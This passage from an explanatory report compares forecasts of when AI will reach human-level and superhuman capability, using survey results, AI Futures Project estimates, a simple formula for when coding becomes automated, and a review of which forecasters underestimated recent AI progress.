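| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Matches a typical human at most professions: 50% by 2040 | Greatly surpasses every human in most professions: 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Beats human workers at every task: 50% by 2047 | Vastly better at all professions: 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Hassabis | By April 2025 | Does pretty much any cognitive task: within 5 years | – |
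| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Automates all coding: most likely in 2027 | Less than a year |
| Metaculus users, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | Passes the site's own tests: median of about 2033 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 | – |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | – | SAR or better: a substantial chance in 2027 |
| Patel | Late 2026 | – | Matches the best experts in every field: by 2030 |

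Every late-2026 forecast in the table is for 2030 or earlier, while the dates in the 2040s come from surveys in 2023 or before. But some forecasts are still long. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that thinks today's methods need major new ideas and gives dates for AGI from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. They include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer.

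Others don't give a date. In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) defended his view of AI as a normal technology, which he holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. He doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Where the decades come from

Some of the disagreement arises because forecasters use different standards for AI, and they may also be predicting different stages of its effects. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because AGI could exist for years before it changed the economy. Only forecasts of what AI can do, like the researcher's, help to date the gap.

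Question wording accounts for much of the spread within surveys, as the 69-year difference shows, but for less of the disagreement between people such as Lifland and Mowshowitz, who choose their own milestones and explain them at length.

Forecasters' beliefs about the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, mostly affect their estimates of the gap between human-level and superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year because AI takes over the research. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation speeds up later progress. Under a wide range of assumptions, the model takes a few years, rather than decades, to go from AI that helps slightly with research to AI that can replace human researchers. The result depends mainly on how quickly AI can take over research tasks,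 which nobody knows. A forecaster who expects the loop to work could shorten their estimate of the gap from the 15 to 30 years implied by the surveys to a year or two.

Beliefs about obstacles can delay both human-level AI and superintelligence. Their effect is clearest in forecasts by people who agree about most of the evidence. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project gave these dates for Automated Coder, assuming that development went as fast as was technically possible:

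| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' dates for a 10% chance of AI automating coding are within five months of each other, but their dates for a 90% chance are 40 years apart, even though they used the same definition and had worked together on the same model. A journalist could truthfully report either that Lifland thought AI might automate coding by the middle of 2027 or that he saw a 10% chance that this would take until after 2070.

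Different estimates of the current trend can't explain a date as late as 2070. Lifland and colleagues describe a simple calculation based on how many times faster AI makes programmers. If that speedup is $u$ today, Automated Coder requires a speedup of $U$, and the quantity $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's estimates in August were $u=2$, $U=20$ and $d=5$. They give a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028.

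| Speedup today | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 10 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.04 times | 10 months | Early 2034 |

The last row combines a speedup that Kokotajlo considers about the lowest possible with a doubling time twice his estimate, and it still gives a date decades before 2070. A forecaster who gives dates that late a real chance has to think the trend might stop, perhaps because AI runs into one of the obstacles to improvement or because the measurements are misleading. Much of the disagreement among people who study the same trends is therefore about how likely those trends are to break.

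People also respond differently to new evidence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included people who had answered Grace and colleagues' questions in 2016. After three more years of progress in AI, these respondents' combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

More recent changes have nearly all been toward earlier dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared the computing power used to train AI with estimates for the human brain, had a median of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses using newer data on computing power and algorithms put the model's central estimate at around 2030, about 20 years earlier.

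METR's report led the AI Futures Project to change its dates by much less than that, but within three months. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months before the report came out. He agrees that shorter forecasts are justified, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast?

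*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

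The table shows some of the forecasts Todd checked. FrontierMath tests AI on very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests it on programming. The time horizon is for tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability.

| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
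| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
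| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's predictions for the two tests were higher than most people's, but still far too low. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

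*AI 2027* predicted slightly faster progress overall than actually occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the progress they could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August, with more data, the group's estimate was 70–90%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

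Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none.

This record is a good reason to distrust long forecasts for skills that a computer can test. It is weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests, because many of them had the same cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low.

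We can't yet tell who is right about the gap, because no forecast about what happens after human-level AI has reached its predicted date. A researcher who expected human-level AI in 2047 and superintelligence in 2070 could be far too late about the first date and still be right about the 23 years between them. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, that researcher could reasonably move the forecast for superintelligence to 2053.

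Most of the misses also involved mathematics, programming or sales of AI, where progress has been fastest. The gap under a strict definition depends on the skills where progress is slowest, and the table doesn't cover how well people predict progress at managing a company or learning a new job. A good forecasting record on other subjects doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and experts discussed the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially.

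*AI 2027* has been relatively accurate so far, but only its early predictions have been tested. Its boldest claim is that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in less than a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress ran at 65% of the scenario's speed throughout, that period would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Nobody can check either timeline until AI has automated all coding.
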